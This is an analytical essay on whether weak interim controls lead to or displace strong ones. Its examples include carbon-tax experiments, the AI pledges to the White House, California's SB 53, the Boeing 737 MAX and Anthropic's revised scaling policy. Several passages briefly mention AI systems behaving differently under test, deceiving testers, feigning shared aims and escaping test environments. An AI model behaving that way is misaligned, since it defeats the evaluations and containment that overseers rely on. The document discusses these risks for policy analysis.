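In six experiments, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested whether offering a weak measure reduces support for a strong one. Participants imagined that they were policymakers and decided whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also choose a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70% chose the tax when it was the only option, and 55% chose it when the nudge was also available, even though they could choose both.

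The effect varied in size. In a follow-up with 800 people, support fell from 72% to 63%, or from 46% to 38% when the description stressed how much the tax would cost consumers. Neither fall was statistically significant by itself. In another experiment, offering the green energy nudge reduced support for the tax from 45% to 26%, but offering a nudge about retirement savings left it almost unchanged at 44%. Participants seem to have treated the green nudge as a replacement for the tax, since a simple reluctance to choose two policies at once would have reduced support with either nudge.

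People with relevant training responded similarly. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy, 76% of those asked about the carbon tax first supported it, compared with 59% of those asked about the nudge first.

The last experiment tested whether explaining how little the nudge would reduce total emissions would restore support for the tax. Without the explanation, support for the tax was 70% when participants considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. When the description of the nudge included the explanation, support for the tax rose to 72% and support for the nudge barely changed.

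These falls can't be used as estimates of p, because participants made hypothetical choices within minutes, whereas real officials have years to see that a nudge is not enough. A fall in support also matters only if it changes the decision. A drop from 76% to 59% leaves a majority in favour, but in another of the experiments support fell from 61% to 43%, which is less than a majority.

The findings are still useful for AI because the payment company could act on them in two ways, neither of which would delay the prompt by more than a meeting. When it asks its managers to approve the prompt, it could also tell them what share of unwanted payments the prompt catches. The managers could also commit to the spending limit before they discuss what to do in the meantime, since considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

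### Voluntary measures that head off a law

Companies can deliberately use a weak control to prevent a strong one. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models citizens who want an environmental law but must first bear the cost of organising a campaign for it. Companies can voluntarily reduce pollution enough that the law would add too little to justify that cost.

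Suppose a law would prevent 9 units of harm and campaigning for it would cost citizens 6. They would campaign and end up 3 units better off. If companies voluntarily prevent slightly more than 3 units first, the law would add slightly less than 6, so the citizens don't campaign. The companies avoid a law that would have cost them more, and the citizens get slightly more than 3 units of protection without paying for a campaign. Maxwell and co-authors identify conditions under which this leaves everyone at least as well off, counting the money both sides save on lobbying.

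Maxwell and co-authors also examined toxic chemical releases in US states. Companies reduced their releases more in states where membership of conservation groups had grown, which they treat as a sign that regulation was more likely. This supports the idea that the threat of a law produces voluntary action, but it doesn't show how often that action then prevented the law.

The reassuring result is less likely to hold for AI because outsiders can't easily see what a pledge achieves. If companies promise to prevent 3 units of harm but prevent only 1.5, citizens who believe the promise still don't campaign, and they get half of what a campaign would have gained them. The model also assumes that the people at risk can organise. Residents near a chemical plant can organise more easily than the scattered victims of a fraudulent seller, and future victims of a disaster can't organise at all.

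### What climate policy shows

Climate policy has a longer record of weak measures followed by strong ones. Many economists consider a carbon price the cheapest way to cut emissions, but governments have often started with easier policies. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, describe how leaders such as California and the European Union promoted clean technologies, mostly before they priced carbon. The early policies made emissions cuts cheaper and created businesses with an interest in further cuts.

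*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) describes four barriers to stricter policy: cost, opposition from groups that profit from the status quo, weak institutions, and other jurisdictions that take advantage by doing less. An early policy succeeds if it lowers at least one barrier without raising the others. It can fail by locking a country into an inferior approach. Pahle and colleagues consider learning the main way to escape this lock-in, so someone has to monitor what the first policy achieves.

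Adopting a weaker policy before a stronger one is common. In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policies leading up to carbon pricing. Their working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), reports that every country that adopted a national carbon price did so late.

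This does not prove that the earlier policies helped. Governments tend to leave the least popular measure until last, so carbon pricing would come late even if the earlier policies had no effect. And a country whose subsidies had permanently displaced a carbon price would not appear among the adopters. Pahle and colleagues set a stricter test, which requires that a barrier existed, that the earlier policy helped remove it, and that the stricter policy followed as a result. They acknowledge that this is very hard to establish.

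In *Starting low, reaching high?*, Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle look for such mechanisms in the EU's emissions trading system and renewable energy rules. They conclude that early versions of a policy can prepare for stricter versions and for other policies. Tools to control costs, compensation for reluctant participants and deliberate learning may all have helped.

The political part of this process does not transfer easily to AI. *Step-by-Step*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes a "green spiral" in which a growing clean energy industry supports stricter climate policy, which makes the industry grow further. Subsidies create companies that earn more as the rules tighten. A pledge to test AI models creates some work for auditors and evaluators, but they are small compared with the developers, and they profit from more auditing, not necessarily from tighter limits.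 The post adds that subsidies become more expensive as the groups that benefit from them grow, so even a successful spiral can create groups that defend the wrong policy.

The other difference between climate policy and AI is time. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points to aviation, where airlines' voluntary practices became the basis of federal rules, but the industry had decades to develop them. He thinks AI may advance too quickly for the same process to finish, and a single catastrophe could leave no chance to learn from mistakes. The parts of the climate record that apply best to AI are therefore the quicker ones, such as making compliance cheaper and training officials.

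### Dickens on weak AI regulation

Michael Dickens, who writes about the risk of human extinction from AI, assessed weak AI regulation in 2026. He wants an international agreement that bans superintelligence until developers can prove it safe. He judges regulation by how much it reduces the risk of extinction, and compared with such a ban, most laws that bind companies are weak. A law that requires a company to publish a document is a hard control by the tests used earlier, but Dickens would class it as weak.

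He expects such laws to have little direct effect. Mandatory tests might catch a dangerous flaw, but an AI capable of killing everyone could probably also deceive its testers. Weak laws could do more by preparing for strong ones. Before governments could enforce a ban, for example, they would need to monitor developers or their hardware to learn who can build advanced AI. Other laws could expose a "warning shot", an incident frightening enough to make governments act before a catastrophe.

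| Weak measure | How it might prepare for a stronger one | Dickens's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Less competition would make a pause easier to agree | They don't reduce competition between US companies |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Results could set the point at which a model must shut down | Models may recognise tests and behave differently |
| Published safety frameworks | Outsiders could press companies to improve them | Companies may write frameworks that commit them to nothing |
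| Whistleblower protection | Staff could expose dangerous conduct and increase support for a law | The effect on extinction risk is probably small |
| Incident reporting | Officials would learn about dangers that had already appeared | There may be no incident until it is too late |
| Advance notice of large training runs | A limit on training would require it | Notice alone may achieve little |

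Dickens is less sure that passing a weak law makes politicians more willing to pass a strong one. He found historical examples for and against, and where a strong law did follow a weak one, a change in public attitudes may have produced both. The most rigorous relevant study he found was the meta-analysis by Beaman and co-authors, which is weak support for a claim about legislatures. He finds the evidence equally unclear on whether weak rules make people feel there is already enough regulation.

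His most serious concern is that campaigners spend time on weak rules when they could be working for strong ones. This is not always a problem. An organisation can publicly support California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, without diverting effort from a stronger bill if none is competing with them. A short statement of support also takes little staff time.

Dickens concludes that weak laws are good but would rather work for much stronger ones, though he admits that the arguments are not decisive. Much depends on how likely a strong measure is to pass. A campaign with a 30% chance of passing a law that removes 1% of the risk is worth as much as one with a 0.6% chance of securing a ban that removes half of the risk. Someone who thinks a ban has a 5% chance should agree with Dickens, while someone who thinks it has a 0.1% chance should work on the weaker law,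 unless that law would make a ban even less likely.

### Safety measures that let systems grow more dangerous

Dickens assumes that a weak measure usually does at least some good. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that a measure can make matters worse even when it works. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

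The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. By a failure, Cappelen and colleagues mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

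Together these premises imply that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this partly as a puzzle, and ask those who reject the conclusion to say which premise is false. The argument does not cover every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

#### Three replies

An optimist denies the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices. Safety also requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage at random. If AI improves both safety and the capacity for harm, the balance between them will fluctuate, and even a brief period when the capacity for harm is ahead could be disastrous.

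Those who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, like someone who puts a net under the climber. This challenges the second premise, because a later failure might then do less harm. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a net also has to be nearly perfect and that some losses, such as deaths, are permanent. But they concede that a measure can both help the climber go higher and limit her fall. Handles fixed to the rock would do this, since she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be a good idea overall.

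The third group of replies, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is about what happens after the first failure. People might learn from it, the benefits of AI might outweigh it, or a later disaster might be coming anyway. In their example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously right if nothing can save the town or the city. They doubt that AI is like this, because an early failure might lead people to protect themselves, just as an attack on the village might prompt the town to.

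#### What the argument depends on

A numerical example illustrates that last reply. Suppose a system will fail early, causing 5 units of harm, unless it has a weak control. It may also fail later, when it is much more powerful, causing 100 units. Let q be the chance that the early failure frightens people into preventing the later one, and m the chance that the weak control helps prevent the later failure in some other way, such as by training regulators. Without the control, the expected harm is 5 + 100(1 − q). With it, the expected harm is 100(1 − m). The control increases expected harm if q exceeds m by more than 5 percentage points.

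The argument therefore depends on whether people learn more from small disasters than from the weak control itself. So far, small failures have stopped development only briefly, as when OpenAI paused training twice after the incidents of summer 2026. Those incidents did lead to repairs, but they were much smaller than what Cappelen and colleagues call a failure. A failure that killed thousands of people might have a much larger effect. But anyone who lets the early failure happen accepts that people will die, with no guarantee of a political response.

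The argument also applies better to some controls than to others. A warning or filter that makes a powerful system acceptable to customers could work like chalk, since it lets the company sell the system widely and build the next one. A hard limit on how powerful the system may become keeps the climber near the ground, so the third premise is false for that kind of control. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. If they are right, we should worry about weak controls that companies use to justify building more powerful systems.

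### The 2023 pledges to the White House

The US government's voluntary agreements with AI companies are the best test so far of whether a soft control leads to a hard one. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* sets out. The companies promised to:

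- test their models for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do
- study risks to society, such as bias and threats to privacy
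- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The pledges were designed as an interim control, to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House said it would seek bipartisan legislation. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to future models more powerful than any then available, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2.

The announcement included no means of enforcement, but the pledges had some legal weight. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that breaks a public promise. Wildeford adds that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. If enough developers adopt a practice voluntarily, a court could hold another developer responsible for neglecting it.

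Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the pledges might become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it. They also noted that the pledges did not specify how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still keep its promise to test.

#### How well companies kept them

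More companies joined later, bringing the total to 16. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all of them on their public disclosures. The average was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

A company that scored zero may have protected its weights but kept its security measures secret. Outsiders could not tell such a company from a careless one, and under that condition a pledge can prevent a law without providing the promised protection. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

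The scores also don't show what the pledges changed. OpenAI might have published most of the same information anyway, and a company with a low score might have disclosed even less without the pledge. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare the companies' conduct before and after they signed, or compare it with the conduct of similar companies that did not sign.

Companies can also quietly drop their promises. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Google removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation.

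#### What followed

Four of the seven companies founded the Frontier Model Forum five days after the announcement. One of the pledges was to create a way to develop shared safety standards, so the pledges plausibly affected at least the timing.

An executive order followed in October 2023, requiring developers to report safety tests of the most powerful models to the government. The White House was already drafting the order when it announced the pledges, so the pledges did not replace it, but they probably didn't prompt it either. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so governments can abandon binding rules as well as voluntary ones. They can also postpone binding rules, as the EU did in 2026 with its duties for high-risk AI.

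No federal law had replaced the pledges by September 2026, when the White House turned to a second voluntary agreement. The pledges may have removed the urgency to pass one. But Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law before anyone made AI pledges, so the delay may have had little to do with them.

#### SB 53

California provides better evidence of a soft control turning into a hard one. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced AI to write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It also requires them to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. Companies can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

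Companies had already been writing such frameworks voluntarily, but not because of the White House pledges, which did not ask for them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies promised governments they would publish frameworks before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. Writing from Paris, Wildeford listed new or updated documents from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. That so many companies published just before the deadline is good evidence that the Seoul promise influenced them.

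The legislative findings in SB 53 also provide some evidence for the next step. They describe published frameworks as an industry best practice, then explain that a law is necessary because not all developers report enough. This comes close to meeting the test that Pahle and colleagues set, since legislators needed a requirement that companies could meet and took one from the voluntary frameworks.

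California's SB 53 built on voluntary practice, but it also grew out of a stronger bill that failed. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. He objected that it singled out large models whether or not they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Psychologists call a similar tactic "door-in-the-face", in which someone asks for a lot, is refused, and then asks for less. *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies* found that it works only when the second request comes soon after the first, so the effect may not explain a law passed a year later.

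SB 53 is a much harder control on companies' paperwork than on their models. It prevents a company from ignoring its framework, but the company decides what the framework contains. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would address quiet revisions such as Anthropic's in 2025, but it would not stop a company from openly weakening its rules. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

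California's SB 53 would lead to a stronger control only if officials used what companies publish to decide which safeguards to require, and it would substitute for one only if legislators treated publication as enough. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, shows that California's law did not end interest in regulating advanced AI elsewhere.

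#### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*.

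The external auditor is an improvement on the 2023 pledges, which Wang and colleagues found outsiders could not reliably check. Its value will depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may inspect and whether anyone outside the company sees the results. If auditors publish their findings, the accord could provide the evidence and trained staff that a later law would need. If they report only to the company's board, legislators would learn little, and companies could still cite the audits as a reason against regulation.

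The accord also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of an earlier pledge from other causes. All six companies except xAI had signed the White House commitments in 2023, so the government already had a model for this kind of agreement. But the accord also followed a summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments, and those incidents could have led to an agreement even without the 2023 pledges.

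It is unclear whether the voluntary accord will delay a law. Signing it did not stop Anthropic from asking for a binding rule. Two months later, Amodei was still calling for a legally required wait before companies use new models in AI research. The effect on legislators matters more. The clearest sign that the accord was substituting for a law would be members of Congress citing it as they dropped a binding bill they had supported. If Congress was never going to pass a bill, the accord has displaced nothing, and any protection it gives is a gain.

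## Making the stronger control arrive

Releasing a weak control first is worthwhile only if the strong one follows. Strong controls are often released late or not at all, usually without anyone deciding to abandon them.

### Why promised controls slip

Once a weak control has reduced complaints, the problem can look solved. The people who promised a stronger control also move on. Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped a commitment from 2023. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that Karnofsky had helped develop the idea behind the original policy but was not at the company when it made its commitments. Competition adds pressure to drop such a promise, since a company that keeps it takes on a burden that its rivals may avoid.

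A company also gets credit when it announces a promise, but pays most of the cost later. Suppose the payment company's engineers need one more week to finish the spending limit, and could earn the company 3 units that week on another project. Each week without the limit costs users 6 units, of which the company bears 1 in refunds and lost customers. Postponing the work gains the company 3 units now and costs it 4 next week, 3 from giving up the other project then and 1 from the missing limit. A manager who weighed both weeks equally would finish the limit, but one who counts next week's costs at half their value sees a loss of only 2 and postpones. The manager faces the same choice the following week and postpones again, so the limit never arrives.

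### Seven ways to keep a schedule

A fixed date makes lateness easy to see, but it fails when the people bound by it can change it. Anthropic's first policy required tests of its models every three months. After one round finished three days late, the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, according to Anthropic's version history. The company argued, perhaps correctly, that rushing the tests made them worse.

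A trigger ties the stronger control to a condition instead of a date, which helps when nobody knows how soon a danger will appear. It fails if the condition is vague, or if the people who judge whether it has been met would lose out by saying so.

With an expiry clause, the interim permission ends unless someone renews it. But renewal could become routine, especially when ending the permission would mean a large loss. Suppose the payment feature provides 9 units of benefit a week and, with the prompt, causes 7 units of harm. Switching it off would lose the net benefit of 2 units. Managers may foresee that nobody will want to do that, which is the time-consistency problem again. A milder fallback is more believable. If restricting payments to a few approved sellers kept 3 units of benefit and caused 1.5 of harm, the net benefit would be 1.5, so imposing the restriction would lose only 0.5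 units a week.

A named owner prevents each team from assuming that another is doing the work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has this role. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains why it mattered for the classifiers that block help with weapons. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live products, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and partners had to run the same safeguards. The officer met regularly with many departments to coordinate this. An owner without reserved staff can do much less, because managers will borrow the engineers for more urgent projects.

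Interim milestones reveal a delay while there is still time to add people or cut other work. They are less useful when they measure activity instead of whether the control works. A team can approve a design document on time and still have no working payment limit, so a better milestone would be a test in which the limit stops every oversized payment.

Outside verification makes it harder for a company to declare its own work finished, but reviewers may check only whether the company followed its procedures, not how well those procedures worked. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, promises a third-party review of this kind about once a year.

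Penalties make delay less attractive. In the example above, a fine of more than 2 units for each late week would persuade the manager to finish. But if the company judges its own compliance, a very large penalty can backfire by giving the company a strong reason to decide that it has met the standard.

### If-then commitments and the Seoul pledges

Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments, which are triggers for AI developers and include delaying deployment if the safeguards aren't ready. One advantage, as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains, is that people can agree on such a commitment without agreeing on how soon the danger will come. Someone who thinks AI will never help make a biological weapon expects never to have to act on the commitment.

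At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks built on this idea. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each framework would state when a severe risk would become "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. If safeguards could not keep the risk below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries also agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds.

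The deadline worked fairly well, since several companies published frameworks just before the French summit. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted only 12 companies that had adopted one by March 2026. At least four of the original 16 had therefore missed the deadline by more than a year, and the pledge carried no penalty for doing so.

The triggers are harder to judge. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them, though it has pledged to take advice from governments and others. A company can keep the promise by setting a threshold it doesn't expect to reach.

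Even when a threshold is clearly defined, it can remain uncertain for a long time whether a model has crossed it. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that its models posed a high risk of helping people make weapons. A trigger that required proof of danger would not have fired during that time, but one that fired unless the model was proven safe would have fired at the start. People who write a trigger should therefore specify which kind it is.

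People can also get used to a danger as it approaches. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments that someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI systems appeared deceptive or pretended to share their developers' aims. It argues that AI systems have since done these things, or nearly done them, and that companies should pause as they would have promised. Another possible explanation for why they haven't paused is that researchers learned that some of this behaviour was less dangerous than it sounded. If a commitment included the reason for its trigger, critics could check whether that reason still applied, which would help them tell whether people had learned something or just got used to the danger.

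### Plans of action and milestones

US federal agencies combine several of these devices when they run computer systems that don't yet meet every security requirement. A senior official must authorise each system and accept the remaining risk. The official can authorise a system that lacks some controls if the agency has a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the weaknesses and the work needed to fix them.

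In its 2001 guidance on these plans, the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to record, for each weakness, the responsible office, the resources required, the milestones and the completion date. Agencies must not overwrite the original date. If they miss it, they enter the new date and the reason separately, so a reader can see, for example, that a repair originally due in March has been postponed twice.

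A visible delay does not always produce action, and a system can keep running after its authorisation expires. In 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, found that 11 of the 21 systems due for a new authorisation that year were running without one. The inspector general recommended that the agency consider shutting such systems down, but the agency kept them running. The following year the agency disclosed that attackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, though the audit does not show that the missing authorisations let the attackers in.

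The Defense Department's newer rules for contractors are stricter. A contractor that handles sensitive information can receive a conditional certificate if it meets at least 80% of the required score and has a plan for the rest, but it cannot postpone certain important controls. It must close the remaining gaps within 180 days, or the certificate expires and the contractor can lose eligibility for contracts that require it. The late contractor bears the loss, and the department can impose it without shutting down a system it needs.

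### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had activated MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down, and it did so repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

The interim control was a set of instructions that Boeing sent to airlines on 6 November and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made mandatory the next day. They described the symptoms and told pilots to switch off the motor that moves the horizontal tail, but did not name MCAS. This was a soft control because it depended on pilots recognising the fault and reacting quickly in a confusing emergency.

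The planned hard control was new software that would compare two sensors and limit how often MCAS could act. On 27 November a Boeing executive told American Airlines pilots that the software might be ready in about six weeks. Boeing submitted a version to the FAA on 21 January 2019, and by March the agency expected to require the change no later than April.

The planes were still flying on 3 December 2018, when the FAA completed an analysis estimating that about 15 more fatal crashes would occur over the life of the fleet if MCAS was not changed. The calculation reportedly assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. A US House committee made the analysis public a year later.

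The estimate of 15 crashes implied a much smaller risk during the gap, because it covered a future fleet of about 4,800 planes. If each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 plane-years of service. About 350 planes were flying at the time, so a five-month gap carried a roughly 1.5% risk of a crash. That may have seemed tolerable, but the figure depended on the assumption about the pilots.

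Nineteen weeks after the first crash, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off and killed 157 people. The crew had switched off the motor, as the instructions required, but could not move the tail by hand at the plane's high speed. They then appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. US investigators put more weight than the Ethiopian report did on the crew's failure to control the speed, but on either account the instructions had not prevented the accident.

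Two crashes are too few to estimate a precise rate, but crews seem to have coped much worse than the FAA assumed. Three crews are known to have faced this malfunction in flight. One, on the Lion Air plane's last flight before its crash, landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The other two crashed, including the only crew that had received the instructions.

The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, after many other countries had done so. It did not approve the revised software until 18 November 2020, more than two years after the first crash, partly because the review found further problems. The plane stayed on the ground while engineers fixed them.

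The FAA could have written its November order so that the permission to fly expired in mid-January unless the agency renewed it. By then, Boeing's six-week forecast would already have proved wrong. The agency might still have renewed the permission, but it would have had to compare the risk of a longer gap with the cost of grounding the fleet.

### Drugs approved before the final trial

The FDA, which regulates medicines in the US, can approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that suggests but does not prove a benefit to patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Since 1992 this "accelerated approval" has given patients earlier access to drugs, some of which later turned out not to help them.

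In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department examined the delays in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*. Of 278 accelerated approvals, 104 had unfinished trials, and 35 of those (34%) had at least one trial past its original completion date. Some trials were more than five years late. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent over $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

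A finished trial doesn't always settle the matter quickly. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023 while its makers contested the withdrawal. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 cancer drug uses that the FDA had approved early between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown that 20 of them (43%) helped patients live longer or better. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, including some without that evidence.

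Early approval may still have been right despite these figures. Patients with a fatal disease may reasonably accept an uncertain drug, and a trial may be late because few people have the disease. But once a company can sell a drug, it has less reason to finish the trial quickly, and patients who can already get the drug have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it.

Congress responded to this problem in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, companies must report their progress about every six months, and the agency can withdraw approval faster. The inspector general's figures describe the system before these changes. The first change is the most relevant to AI. A developer could similarly have to start building the stronger control before releasing a product with the weaker one.

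### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act originally required providers of many high-risk AI systems to comply from 2 August 2026. These include systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Providers of AI built into already regulated products, such as medical devices, had until August 2027.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main deadline, delayed one date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the other by a year, to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

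Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not yet know how to comply. The Act describes its requirements in general terms and relies on European standards bodies for the technical details. The standards were due in 2025 but were not ready, and several countries had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the law. The Commission had also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Companies that had to comply without this help might spend heavily on the wrong measures, and small companies would struggle most.

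Opponents replied that the postponement leaves people exposed to systems legislators had already judged risky, penalises companies that prepared on time, and suggests that others can win a delay by being late. In November 2025 a group of 127 civil society organisations condemned the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of people's rights.

The delay also has a more lasting effect because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the provider later changes their design significantly. A hiring system launched in early 2027 might therefore be exempt from duties that would have applied to it under the original date. In the earlier model, the postponement lengthens the gap and also lowers the share of harm that the hard control will eventually prevent.

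The argument about standards is a good reason for some delay, since enforcing rules that companies can't interpret would protect few people. It is a weaker reason for postponing every duty, because some requirements, such as keeping records and assigning a person to oversee the system, depend less on detailed technical standards and could have started earlier.

The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. The European Parliament and member states preferred to keep only the dates. Fixed dates give companies certainty and prevent the Commission from postponing the start by declaring the standards unready, but the duties will now wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early. The legislators can also move the dates again. An interim deadline for the standards,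 with an obligation to publish simpler official guidance if the standards bodies missed it, would have dealt with the cause of the delay more directly.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic described its earlier safety policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 protections, but protection against theft by the most capable states is now mostly a recommendation to the industry.

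Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has not matched. Both promises apply only to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress or have a similar effect in other fields, and both require strong or clear evidence about competitors. In April the company added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not oblige it to pause.

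#### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is competition. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that stopping training would not help anyone.

Another reason Karnofsky gives is that the old pledge put staff under enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have forced a unilateral pause. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also thinks the safeguards for those thresholds were out of reach in the time available, and goals that nobody believed achievable gave staff little direction.

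By contrast, he credits the old policy with much of Anthropic's progress against jailbreaks. That goal was difficult but possible, and staff knew the leadership had promised it publicly. He concludes that ambitious but achievable targets work best, just as he runs a faster 5K when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record. His account is useful evidence about how a public goal can coordinate a company, though he is defending a policy he helped write.

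Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the change to pressure from the Pentagon, which was then in a dispute with Anthropic. Karnofsky writes that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the dispute is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

#### The critics' reply

Critics objected most to how Anthropic had presented the old policy. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The same person argued that a promise isn't a commitment if the company can change it at any time. In a second post, thezvi added that many people had relied on the promises when making important decisions.

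Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of this, that he always expected the policy to change, and that it contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund write that the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. But they agree that the company gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it.

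The escape clause makes the change smaller than the headlines suggested, but it is still substantial. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and need a reason to weaken them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and needs a reason to strengthen them. When the evidence about competitors is unclear, as it usually will be, the policy no longer favours caution.

Williams and Freund eventually came to a cautiously positive view, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. But they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the published plans but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the company moves into danger through a series of small decisions.

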